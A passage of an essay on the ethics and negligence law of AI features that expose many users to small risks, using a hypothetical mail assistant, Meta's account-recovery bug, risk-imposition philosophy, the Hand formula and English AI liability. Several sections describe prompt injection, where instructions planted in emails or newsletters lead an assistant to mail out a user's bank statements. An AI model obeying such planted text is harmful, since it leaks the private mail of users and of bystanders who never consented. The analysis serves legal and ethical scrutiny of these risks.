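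This also means that a user's consent to a feature shouldn't last indefinitely. Dougherty discusses someone who agrees to an unannounced surprise and then gets punched. They agreed to a surprise, but presumably had something like a birthday party in mind. If Ana turned on an assistant that wrote summaries, she didn't agree to one that sends mail, even if Postbox puts both behind the same switch. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that consent to agents can't be static, because a single request may set off a long series of actions across several services.

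Asking users for consent again for each major new power would add a few questions over the years. That is a reasonable burden, provided the firm doesn't also ask about every small improvement, which would train people to click yes.

### People whose consent the switch cannot collect

Suppose Postbox explains the assistant clearly, and Ana understands the explanation and turns the assistant on. Nobody has asked Ben for his consent, even though his test results are in her mailbox.

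Ben gave up some control of his email when he pressed send, as Postbox might point out. Ana may keep it, print it or show it to a friend who is a doctor, and Ben must have known that her mail provider would store it and scan it for spam. But his permission, like permission for a surprise, covers only roughly what he could have had in mind. When he wrote to his sister years ago, he could hardly have been thinking of an assistant that takes instructions from strangers. Ana can accept risks only to her own secrets, so she can't release Postbox from whatever it owes Ben.

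*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders, and suggests that agents acting for several people may need some form of group consent. This would quickly become unworkable for a mailbox. If Ana has 300 correspondents and each has a 1% chance of refusing (both invented figures), the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^300, or about 5%. One correspondent who dislikes AI could stop almost anyone from using an assistant.

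Postbox could let senders mark messages that assistants must not open. This would help with future mail, if senders remembered to mark it, but not with test results that Ben sent years ago. Ben therefore has to rely mostly on limits that apply whether or not anyone consents, such as keeping old mail out of the assistant's reach unless Ana asks for a particular message.

At work, an administrator can accept the risk to the company's price lists and contracts because they belong to the company. The employer may also have good reasons to turn the assistant on, and perhaps the authority to do so, but its decision does not mean that employees have consented to the risk to their personal information, such as a sick note or messages about a quarrel with a manager.

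Giving each employee a switch wouldn't entirely solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes patients whose own doctor asks them to join a study. Even if the doctor makes no threat, a patient may worry that refusing will affect their care, and many people think this worry makes the consent involuntary. An employee whose manager is enthusiastic about AI has a similar reason to say yes, especially if the manager can see who has turned it on. To get freely given consent, the employer would have to hide individual choices from managers and make sure that people who decline can still do their jobs. It could also give all staff a folder the assistant cannot open, so that they can use the assistant for work without exposing the sick note.

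## When is it wrong to impose a small risk on many people?

A firm that exposes people like Ben to attack without their consent needs some other justification. Philosophers have debated for decades what could justify imposing risk without consent, mostly using examples about guns, aeroplanes and toasters.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. Most people would say the man violated his neighbour's rights without injuring him. The natural explanation is that we have a right not to be put at risk by others. But the man also puts his neighbour at risk whenever he makes toast, because toasters occasionally start fires. A right against every risk imposed without consent would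 forbid making toast or driving to work, while having no right against risk at all would let people endanger one another's lives as long as nobody was hurt.

In an invented example, a firm adds an AI feature to 100 million accounts. The feature is worth 50 cents a year to each account holder, or $50 million in all, but it gives each account an extra 1 in 5,000 chance per year of a takeover, which costs the victim $300. The firm should then expect 100,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20,000 extra victims a year, who together lose $6 million. Each account holder's expected loss is only $300 ÷ 5,000, or 6 cents a year. Few people would spend a minute avoiding a 6-cent risk, but 20,000 victims is about the number in Meta's breach notice.

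### Drawing a line

Smith shows that we can't solve the problem by saying people have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Suppose the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chambered guns, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of a shot is now 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but a bystander could still rightly wrestle the gun from him.

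A threshold can also permit a risk just because it is spread over many people. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between those two figures would forbid dumping in the pond but allow it in the river. Yet the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A mass-market service is like the river, because a rule based only on each account's 1 in 5,000 risk would treat a launch to 500 accounts the same as a launch to 100 million.

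McCarthy prefers to say that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine to save their own life. Smith objects that wanting toast is hardly as good a reason, so McCarthy has to give rights very little weight. McCarthy could still condemn the man with the revolver because he intends to endanger his neighbour, while the toast-maker only foresees a danger. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on his neighbour because somebody offers him toast for doing so. This man has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly any better than the first. For the same reason, a deployer does little to excuse itself by pointing out that it never wanted attackers to get in.

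Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster fire needs some fault to explain it, whereas in Russian roulette the loaded chamber can come up without anything going wrong. On this test, Meta's missing address check resembles a faulty toaster. A mail assistant that obeys instructions planted in a newsletter may be closer to the revolver, because no part of it has broken. That seems too harsh for a 6-cent risk, since scam emails also succeed without anything breaking, and nobody thinks offering a mailbox is as wrong as playing Russian roulette with someone.

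### Is exposure already a harm?

Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Many philosophers would agree that Beth wronged Adam, but they disagree about whether she harmed him. Claire Finkelstein, among others, thinks a risk can itself be a harm. If she is right, the risk of a takeover also harms the 99,980,000 account holders who escape one this year.

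It is hard to say what they have lost, since their accounts work as before and most of them will never hear of the danger. If the firm counted 6 cents of harm for every account as well as $300 for each victim, it would count the same danger twice and get a total of $12 million. Smith also points out that this view doesn't solve the original problem, because it implies that the toast-maker harms his neighbours every morning.

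John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk affects people's autonomy. A hidden trap in a field takes away a safe path, even from a walker who goes round it. Similarly, Ana has lost the option of a mailbox that strangers can't give instructions to. This explains why she can object before anything happens, and why a working off switch matters, since it restores that option. But a very small risk takes away very little autonomy, so we can't show that a 6-cent risk is wrong by appealing to autonomy alone.

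According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, Oberdiek also judges risks by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act. A firm that never tested its feature therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the risk.

Oberdiek argues against Judith Jarvis Thomson, who relied on the actual facts, which may become clear only afterwards. In her essay "Imposing Risks" (1983), Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She argues that turning on the stove was permissible, but that she ought not to have caused the death. This would explain why a careful firm might still owe its victims an apology. Critics reply that the two claims can't both be true, because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

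The claims are even harder to reconcile for a firm with 100 million accounts. A cook has no reason to expect a death, but this firm can expect about 20,000 takeovers. If it ought not to contribute to those takeovers, the launch seems impermissible.

### Paying for the risk

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from strong individual rights and admits that risk is a serious problem for them. If stealing a penny violates a right, then even the smallest certain harm counts, and it is unclear how likely a harm must be before the risk of it counts too. He considers three policies: forbid the risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates those harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed. For the AI feature, the firm would either not launch it, pay $300 to each of 20,000 victims, or pay 6 cents to each of 100 million account holders. Either payment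 would total $6 million.

Nozick thought that paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer than letting people impose risks on each other without payment, but far too cumbersome. An online firm could cheaply credit 6 cents to every account, but it would have to know the size of the risk, and no usable incident rate is public. It also couldn't credit Ben, who has no account.

Nozick doubts that compensation makes every act acceptable. If a man hears that somebody may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Others who hear the same will be afraid too, and those whose arms aren't broken will get nothing for it. If the threat is to his car instead, he won't worry much. Losing an account for a week is more like losing the car. But Nozick adds that people may dread humiliation or embarrassment even if they know they will be fully compensated.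 A stranger reading Ana's letters from the clinic seems closer to that kind of harm.

Asking first is also fairer. If a firm pays victims exactly what they lost, it keeps all the profit from the arrangement, whereas users who could refuse might bargain for a share. Nozick therefore accepts payment afterwards only when getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly. That exception might cover Ben, but not Ana, since Postbox can easily ask her when she logs in.

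The most practical objection is that some people can't pay. A start-up with 100 million users and $2 million in the bank could not cover a year's expected losses. Nozick recognizes that forbidding such people to act limits the freedom of many who would never hurt anyone, while allowing them to act makes others bear the losses. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and duties to compensate. Holm concludes that unless someone can say which level of risk matters morally, a right against risk seems untenable because it would threaten ordinary activities.

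### Six cents each, or 20,000 victims?

Cost-benefit reasoning adds up everyone's gains and losses instead of searching for a line. By this reasoning, the firm should launch the feature because it produces $50 million of benefit and $6 million of loss. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the main objection, that a big enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. The sum is the same whether people take a risk for their own benefit or expose someone else to it.

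In *So severe and close restraint*, Bognar reports the related complaint that such sums ignore the separateness of persons, but he doubts that the usual alternative does better. Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning can also reply that anyone who accepts road traffic already lets small benefits to many people outweigh deaths among a few.

That alternative is contractualism, which Thomas Scanlon developed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that on this theory an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual complaint takes priority. Killing Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort would therefore be wrong, because his complaint is stronger than any one of theirs, and theirs can't be added together.

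Bob is certain to die, but when a firm imposes a risk, nobody knows in advance who will suffer. Contractualists who agree on the facts still disagree about when to compare people's complaints. On the *ex ante* view, they compare each person's prospects before the launch. Every account holder gains 50 cents and has an expected loss of 6 cents, so nobody has a good complaint and the firm may go ahead. On the *ex post* view, they compare what people will foreseeably end up suffering, even if nobody can name the victims yet. It is almost certain that some people will lose $300, while the most that anyone loses without the feature is 50 cents, so the firm must not launch.

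In "Contractualism and Social Risk", Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A parent who cared only about their own child might well choose the riskier vaccine, and Frick thinks giving it to all the children is justifiable to each of them, although about 1,000 will die.

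In *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Korbinian Rüger objects that Frick has reintroduced the adding-up. When every account holder has the same risk and the same benefit, the ex ante view divides the $50 million benefit and the $6 million expected loss by 100 million, so whichever is larger in total is also larger per person. The ex ante view departs from cost-benefit reasoning only when the gains and losses fall on different people. If the $50 million went instead to a billion outsiders at 5 cents each, imposing the risk would still be justified on cost-benefit reasoning but not on the ex ante view, because each account holder expects to lose 6 cents and nobody gains more than 5.

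The ex ante verdict also depends on what the firm knows about its victims. Suppose it learns that attackers will target only the 200,000 accounts with short usernames. Their owners now have a 1 in 10 chance of a takeover and an expected loss of $30, so the launch becomes wrong, even though its victims will be the same. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen criticises ex ante views for giving moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. The owners of short usernames would probably consider this information relevant. But without a duty to investigate like Oberdiek's, the firm could make its launch look more acceptable by not finding out who was in danger.

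A related problem arises when a firm has time to repair only one of two flaws. Suppose one gives 1,000 accounts a 1 in 10 chance of a takeover, and the other gives 100 million accounts a 1 in 5,000 chance. The ex ante view favours the 1,000 users, who each face the larger expected loss ($30), although repairing their flaw would prevent 100 takeovers and repairing the other would prevent 20,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, studies this tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that the ex ante view matches common intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not in all. In this case, it is hard to defend allowing 20,000 takeovers in order to prevent 100.

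The ex post view also has problems. Taken strictly, it would forbid air travel, because falling aircraft parts will eventually injure someone on the ground. Its verdict also depends on the size of the service, because Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if at least one person is likely to suffer it. On a service with only 500 accounts, the chance that the feature leads to any takeover in a year is about 10%, so the firm might be free to launch it. Yet 200,000 such firms would together have the same number of victims, 20,000.

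Because only the strongest complaint counts, a single user could also reverse the ex post verdict. If somebody with poor eyesight gets $400 worth of help from the feature, their complaint against a ban outweighs each victim's $300 complaint. Making the feature opt-in would avoid this conflict.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That seems right, since an account takeover harms its victim, and the constant danger of one matters to every user. But a firm would still need to know how much weight to give each.

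### Who gains from the danger?

Most people accept the dangers of traffic partly because they drive too. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks because each gains the same freedom. The same idea underlies Fletcher's reciprocity theory in the law of negligence. This idea applies poorly to a mail provider, because Ana poses no comparable danger to Postbox.

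Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends listing who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, then looking for troubling combinations. Ana bears the risk and gets some benefit, but has very little say in the decision. Ben bears the risk with no benefit and no say. Postbox decides and profits, while the mail at risk belongs to other people.

Hansson has also proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can pass this test, unlike playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The AI feature probably passes for account holders who get 50 cents of benefit for 6 cents of risk, provided that the firm doesn't concentrate the risk on a few of them.

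It is hard to decide what counts as the system. Ben has benefited from email for years, so perhaps he ought to accept its newest danger if the system is email as a whole, but he gets nothing if it is only Postbox's assistant. Firms will prefer the broader description. One way to decide is to ask whether the larger system can work without the new risk. Email worked well for Ben before the assistant arrived, so the benefits of email can't justify exposing him to the new risk.

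### Four versions of the launch

The table changes one thing at a time. When only others benefit, the $50 million goes to 10 million people outside the exposed group, at $5 each. The cheap safeguard costs $500,000 a year and would prevent 90% of the takeovers. Except where the table mentions compensation, the firm has no practical way to pay any.

| Theory | Exposed people share the benefit | Only others benefit | Only others benefit, but each victim gets $300 | Benefit shared, but the firm skips a cheap safeguard |
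|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong to skip it |
| Ex ante contractualism | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong to skip it |
| Ex post contractualism | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong, with or without the safeguard |
| Fair system of risk-taking | Allowed if the firm spreads the risk fairly | Wrong, unless the exposed gain in some other way | Doubtful, since the exposed still gain nothing | Wrong to skip it |

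Nozick is missing from the table because he leaves the choice between his three policies partly open. Of the theories there, only the fair-system principle gives a different verdict when the benefit goes to other people. The ex ante view still permits the risk, because a $5 gain is larger than a 6-cent expected loss. This is a serious weakness if the exposed people include bystanders like Ben, who would bear a risk only for the convenience of strangers.

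Compensation changes the ex post verdict, because a victim who gets the full $300 no longer has the strongest complaint. The payments would total $6 million out of a $50 million benefit. The ex ante view also favours compensation where practical, since it improves everyone's prospects, but it gives no reason why the money should go to the victims.

Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a falling aircraft part. The risk was one in a million and full compensation would be $500,000, so paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as fully compensating those who are injured. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

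A defender of the ex ante view could reply that people would rather have insurance, because they dislike large losses. Endörfer answers that a slightly bigger payment in advance would usually persuade them to forgo it. On the ex ante view, the firm could therefore credit 7 cents to every account and compensate none of the 20,000 victims. This is good evidence that a theory of risk shouldn't be based only on people's prospects beforehand.

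Skipping the cheap safeguard is wrong under all four theories. It would save the firm half a cent per account but add 5.4 cents of expected loss. Contractualists can object using a principle Endörfer takes from Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. So we can criticise a firm that left out an address check without first settling which theory is right.

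The theories would again give different answers if the safeguard cost $10 million a year, more than the $5.4 million in losses it prevented. Cost-benefit reasoning would not require it, and neither would the ex ante view if account holders had to pay 10 cents each for it. The ex post view would still require it unless the firm compensated victims, because 10 cents is a much smaller burden than $300. The Hand formula, a legal test of negligence, compares costs and benefits in a similar way.

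A firm also can't be sure that the risk is 1 in 5,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between failure rates that engineers know from long experience and experts' estimates for a new kind of component, which need continual updating. If the true rate were 1 in 500, the feature would have 200,000 victims a year and cost each account holder an expected 60 cents, more than the 50 cents it is worth to them. The launch would then be wrong even under the most permissive theories in the table. A firm that relies on a low estimate therefore has to keep checking it and be ready to withdraw the feature.

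### Harms that $300 does not repair

The example assumes that money can make up for an account takeover. Often it can, but a violent former partner who gets in may find the owner's new address, and an intruder may reveal that somebody is gay to a family that will reject them. If one victim in a thousand suffered harm like this, that would be 20 people a year. The average loss of $300 could include a dollar figure for their harm without coming close to compensating any of them.

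In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to risk harm that money can't compensate but people can repair, if the harm would exceed what they could realistically repair. This is a demanding but practical standard for account takeovers. A firm whose support staff can restore 2,000 accounts a year should not launch a feature that it expects to cause 20,000 people to lose theirs, however much money it has set aside for compensation.

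Imposing a risk can be wrong even if the victims are fully compensated. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five chambers of a six-chambered gun, fires at a stranger's legs and pays for any injury. The stranger can reject this treatment however much they are paid. A deployer comes close to the same attitude if it knows of a flaw and decides not to fix it because paying victims is cheaper.

The ex post view can allow a large rollout even if it causes harm that nobody can repair, because Endörfer makes an exception when a ban would cause comparable harm to more people. Ambulances may break traffic rules because doing so saves more people than it kills. Account recovery could also qualify. Suppose a support tool lets thieves take 20,000 accounts a year, but without it 50,000 people who are locked out would never get their photographs and messages back. Both groups lose much the same thing, so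 preventing the larger number of losses can justify the tool. The argument works only if no safer tool would rescue nearly as many people. Meta could hardly have used this argument to defend a tool without a working address check.

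## What does negligence demand of the firm?

An Instagram account owner who sued Meta for negligence would have to prove that Meta owed them a duty of care, that Meta breached it by taking less care than a reasonable firm would, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was foreseeable and of a kind the law compensates. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's guide to English law on the subject, gives essentially the same elements.

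Duty and loss are harder to establish for a stolen account than for a broken leg, but breach is the element that concerns the firm's conduct and determines which precautions it had to take. The standard is objective, so engineers who did their best may still have fallen short of it.

### A formula from a sunken barge

The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Second Circuit, 1947). In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly, and it drifted off with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the evening before.

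The barge's owner sought compensation from the companies responsible for the tug, which argued that the owner had also been careless. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

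Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and wartime crews were in a hurry, so somebody might well moor a barge badly. A bargee had to be free to go ashore at times, but the owner should have had one aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand later complained, in Moisan v. Loftus (1949), that statistics on the probability of harm are never available, and they are still unavailable for AI features. American judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would do rather than apply a formula, so Hand's test is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating an answer.

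### The missing check

The firm with 100 million accounts expects its feature to cause $6 million of losses a year. Suppose an address check would cost $1 million a year and prevent 90% of those losses. Leaving it out is negligent, because the check would prevent $5.4 million of losses a year, more than it would cost. The firm should compare the check's cost with $5.4 million rather than $6 million, because a precaution's benefit is only the harm it would prevent.

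Even if the feature is worth far more to users than the harm it does, that doesn't excuse the firm for omitting the check, because users could have had the same benefit with the check in place. If the benefit is $50 million a year, the net gain with the check is $50 million minus $0.6 million of remaining losses and $1 million for the check, or $48.4 million. Without the check, the net gain is $44 million.

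The feature's benefits matter if the precaution would reduce them. Cancelling the launch would sacrifice $50 million of benefit to avoid $6 million of harm, so Hand's test does not require it. A claimant's lawyer would therefore do better to name a cheap check the firm left out than to argue that the firm should never have launched the feature.

Meta's check failed because of a bug. Even careful firms ship bugs, so negligence depends more on whether Meta tested the tool as a reasonable firm would have. If each of the 20,225 accounts in its breach notice represents a $300 loss, the total is about $6.1 million, and a $5,000 test would have been worth running even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the takeovers. A test that asked the tool to send a link to the wrong address would have had a much better chance.

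### When a precaution is costly or unreliable

The answer is less clear for precautions that are expensive or work only some of the time. All the costs in the table are invented. The row on filters assumes that the same $6 million loss comes from planted instructions instead of a missing address check.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss it would prevent | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
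| Address check | $1 million | $5.4 million | Yes |
| Human review of unusual resets, added to the check | $2 million | $0.3 million | No |
| The same review, if takeovers are ten times as common | $2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Filter for planted instructions | $3 million | $0.3 million to $4.6 million | Depends on the attackers |
| Cancelling the launch | $50 million of lost benefit | $6 million | No |

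Human review would stop half of the takeovers that get past the check. Whether the firm must pay for that review depends on how common takeovers are, which the firm may not know. A court would judge the firm by the risk it should have known about, so an untested low estimate would be a poor defence.

The range for the filter comes from Anthropic's tests of coding agents, which are only a rough guide to how a mail assistant would perform. Experts for the firm and for the victims could cite the same test, because the savings depend on whether attackers persist. If attackers try once and move on, a filter that stops 77% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, as Anthropic's did, would save about $4.6 million. If they keep trying, it might save only $0.3 million, because the filter fully protected two of the 38 scenarios that attackers could break without it.

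The burden of a precaution also includes the trouble it causes users. Suppose Postbox considers requiring users to click to confirm each message its assistant sends, which would prevent 60% of a $6 million loss, or $3.6 million. If 10 million people each send 50 messages a year through the assistant, and each click takes three seconds, users lose about 417,000 hours. If their time is worth $10 an hour, the clicks cost $4.2 million, which is more than the loss they prevent, so Postbox need not require them. But if it is worth $5 an hour, they cost only $2.1 million, and Postbox is negligent if it leaves them out.

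It would be odd if Ana's claim depended on the price put on three seconds. Her lawyer could avoid the problem by proposing that the firm require a click only when a message goes to someone the user has never written to. If such messages are a tenth of the total, the cost falls to about $0.4 million at the higher price, and most of the protection against strangers remains.

### Risks that run one way

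On the economic reading of negligence, a firm must take precautions under Hand's formula as long as they save more than they cost. A firm that has done so owes nothing to people who are harmed anyway, even though it chose to expose them to the risk.

George Fletcher challenged this reading in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972). He argued that people should recover for harm from a risk that is greater in degree and different in kind from any risk they impose in return. When a plane crashes into a house, the pilot has exposed the homeowner to a danger the homeowner never posed to the pilot, so the homeowner should recover even if the pilot flew carefully. Two pilots who collide in the air expose each other to similar risks, so one should recover only if the other flew badly. How useful flying is to society doesn't affect either answer.

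By this test, Ana has a strong claim against Postbox. She can't make its software send her the firm's bank statements, and Ben poses even less of a threat to it. Postbox would owe them compensation even if it had taken every precaution worth its cost. Fletcher allowed excuses such as unavoidable ignorance, but a firm that knew about prompt injection could hardly plead ignorance.

However, the test may cover too many cases. A restaurant exposes its diners to a risk of food poisoning that they don't impose on it, and Postbox's ordinary mail service exposed Ana to break-ins long before it had an assistant. If every one-way risk between a firm and its customers counted, most businesses would have to insure everyone they served. Fletcher answers that people must accept a background level of risk that everyone shares. It's debatable whether a mail assistant is part of that background, but a firm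 shouldn't be able to make it part of the background just by turning it on for everyone.

Corrective justice theories start from the relationship between the wrongdoer and the person harmed. On Ernest Weinrib's version, the firm must repair a loss because its wrong caused it, and the convenience of millions of other users is irrelevant. This fits a remark by Lord Reid in Bolton v Stone (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. The House of Lords found the club not liable because the chance of such an injury was very small. But Lord Reid said that if a cricket ground creates a substantial risk, nobody should play there, however hard the risk is to prevent.

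Applied to Postbox, that remark is stricter than Hand's formula if the danger to users is substantial, because the firm can't then defend itself by saying that a safeguard cost too much. It is more lenient if the danger is very small, because the firm may then be free to ignore it. A 1 in 5,000 risk to each account that will almost certainly produce thousands of victims is hard to classify as either substantial or very small.

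In John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky's civil recourse theory, a lawsuit is a power that victims may choose to use to demand an answer from whoever wronged them. The owner of an Instagram account who spent days unable to reach anyone at Meta might value being able to demand an answer as much as the money. On this theory the firm must have wronged the particular person who sues, so users who escaped the attack have no claim, even though the firm exposed them to the same danger.

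All these theories support a claim by a victim whose account Meta would have protected with a working address check. They disagree about whether a firm must pay when it took good care and still caused harm. Fletcher would usually make it pay, while most corrective justice and civil recourse theorists would first require some wrong. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks both the law and ordinary moral thought are deeply divided over when justice between two parties requires fault.

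### When the rest of the industry does no better

A firm might also argue that it did what its competitors do. Hand had considered that defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter.

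Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, while the others left that to their crews. In the passage that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints for economics students, Judge Hand conceded that reasonable care is usually common care. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. He found that radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and that the companies that didn't supply them had been "too slack".

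Industry practice is still useful evidence because it can show what a precaution costs and whether it works. Even Hand, in the barge case, left open whether custom might determine a bargee's duty to stay aboard at night. Custom matters more for professionals such as doctors, whom English courts generally compare with a reasonable body of their own profession. A mail provider has no comparable claim to set its own standard.

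A firm can't defend launching an AI feature on by default just by listing rivals that did the same. Once one firm has shown that a precaution is practical, others will find it harder to call that precaution unreasonable. Microsoft gave its Windows agents limited accounts, activity logs and a setting that was off by default. A competitor that gave its agent unrestricted access to the computer would have to explain why those limits didn't suit its product.

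An essay in Noema is more pessimistic about negligence, arguing that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that victims can prove would have prevented the injury. Requiring the precautions to be well established is narrower than Hand's rule, since radios were far from well established on tugs in 1928. But having to prove that a precaution would have prevented the injury is a real obstacle for victims.

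The barge owners could overcome it because a master who did receive a forecast took his tow into the Delaware Breakwater, and three others followed. A victim of prompt injection may have no such evidence. Suppose Postbox left out a filter that stops 40% of attacks. Under the usual standard of proof, Ana would have to show that the filter would more likely than not have stopped the attack on her. She would lose, because the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. Every victim could lose for the same reason, even though the filter would have spared 40 in every 100. Victims could make their case much more easily if the missing precaution was one that reliably blocks an action, such as a rule against writing to new recipients.

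### What a firm's own warnings prove

A firm can be negligent only if a reasonable firm would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, though not necessarily its details. Yao notes that a developer can't predict which error a model will make or which steps an agent will choose, but cites Lior's argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but not determine how to divide blame among several parties.

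Microsoft and OpenAI have both publicly acknowledged the danger of prompt injection, so neither could plausibly say that a leak caused by planted text was unforeseeable. A firm that publishes nothing is only slightly better off, because courts ask what it should have known, and the National Cyber Security Centre's warning is also public.

A firm can know about a risk without being negligent. Car makers know that people will crash their cars, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them negligent. A published warning mainly stops the firm from disputing that it knew about the risk, so the dispute becomes about how it responded. If the warning came out before the launch, it also shows what the firm knew when it decided to go ahead.

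Meta designed the tool to refuse unfamiliar addresses, and the only sensible reason to do so was that an impostor might ask for a link. Meta may not have known about the bug that made this check fail, but the check is good evidence that the company foresaw the danger, even without a warning.

A warning that users can act on also counts as a precaution by the firm, and a user who ignores it may recover less in damages. But the warning does little for people who never saw it, and nothing for Ben.

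This gives firms an incentive to keep quiet. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that changing the liability rules can't fully fix this. US federal courts already bar claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so Meta can promise a better address check without giving its victims that evidence. The rule doesn't cover warnings from before the accident, and extending it to them would deprive victims of some of their best evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the opposite approach, making developers pay extra damages if they cause harm after failing to investigate or disclose the risk.

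### How English law might apply

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest official attempt to apply these principles to AI. The taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but it may well influence judges because they have decided so few cases on AI.

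The taskforce concludes that English law needs no special regime for AI. It expects contracts to allocate most of the risk, and negligence law to cover much of the rest. An AI system is not a legal person, so a negligence claim has to identify carelessness by people. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that for a chatbot's false statements, the taskforce would focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the output. The same approach would suit the Instagram case, where who connected the chatbot to password resets and how they tested it matter more than what it wrote.

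Two of the taskforce's conclusions support different answers on liability for prompt injection. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. But the taskforce also thinks a firm is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the firm should have used its power to prevent the misuse.

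The theft of Ana's bank statements fits both descriptions, since a criminal planted the instruction and the assistant carried it out without anyone's approval. Postbox would argue that this was criminal misuse. Ana could answer that the exception applies even if it was, because Postbox could have removed the send tool or required a click before sending. Her answer seems better, although a court would still have to decide whether Postbox should have done either.

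In its statement, the taskforce compares the maker of a general-purpose model with a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman, which questions several parts of the statement, replies that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. The comparison is weaker still for a deployer. A knife maker loses control of the knife once it sells it, but Postbox runs the assistant on its own computers and can change it overnight.

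This control may even create a duty of care. The taskforce suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed one if it has released updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it could discourage firms from fixing their products, but thinks firms probably have a stronger incentive to fix them. A firm that doesn't fix a known flaw makes an injury more likely, and may be in breach if a court finds that it owed a duty even without releasing an update.

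The taskforce also thinks courts could draw inferences against a defendant whose poor records make it hard to establish what happened. This would give Postbox a reason to log what its assistant opens and sends. Without a log, Postbox might be unable to show that a theft had another cause, and so might have to pay for it.

### Who has to prove what

A victim usually has to explain how the firm was careless, although the firm holds nearly all the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes easing this burden with a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

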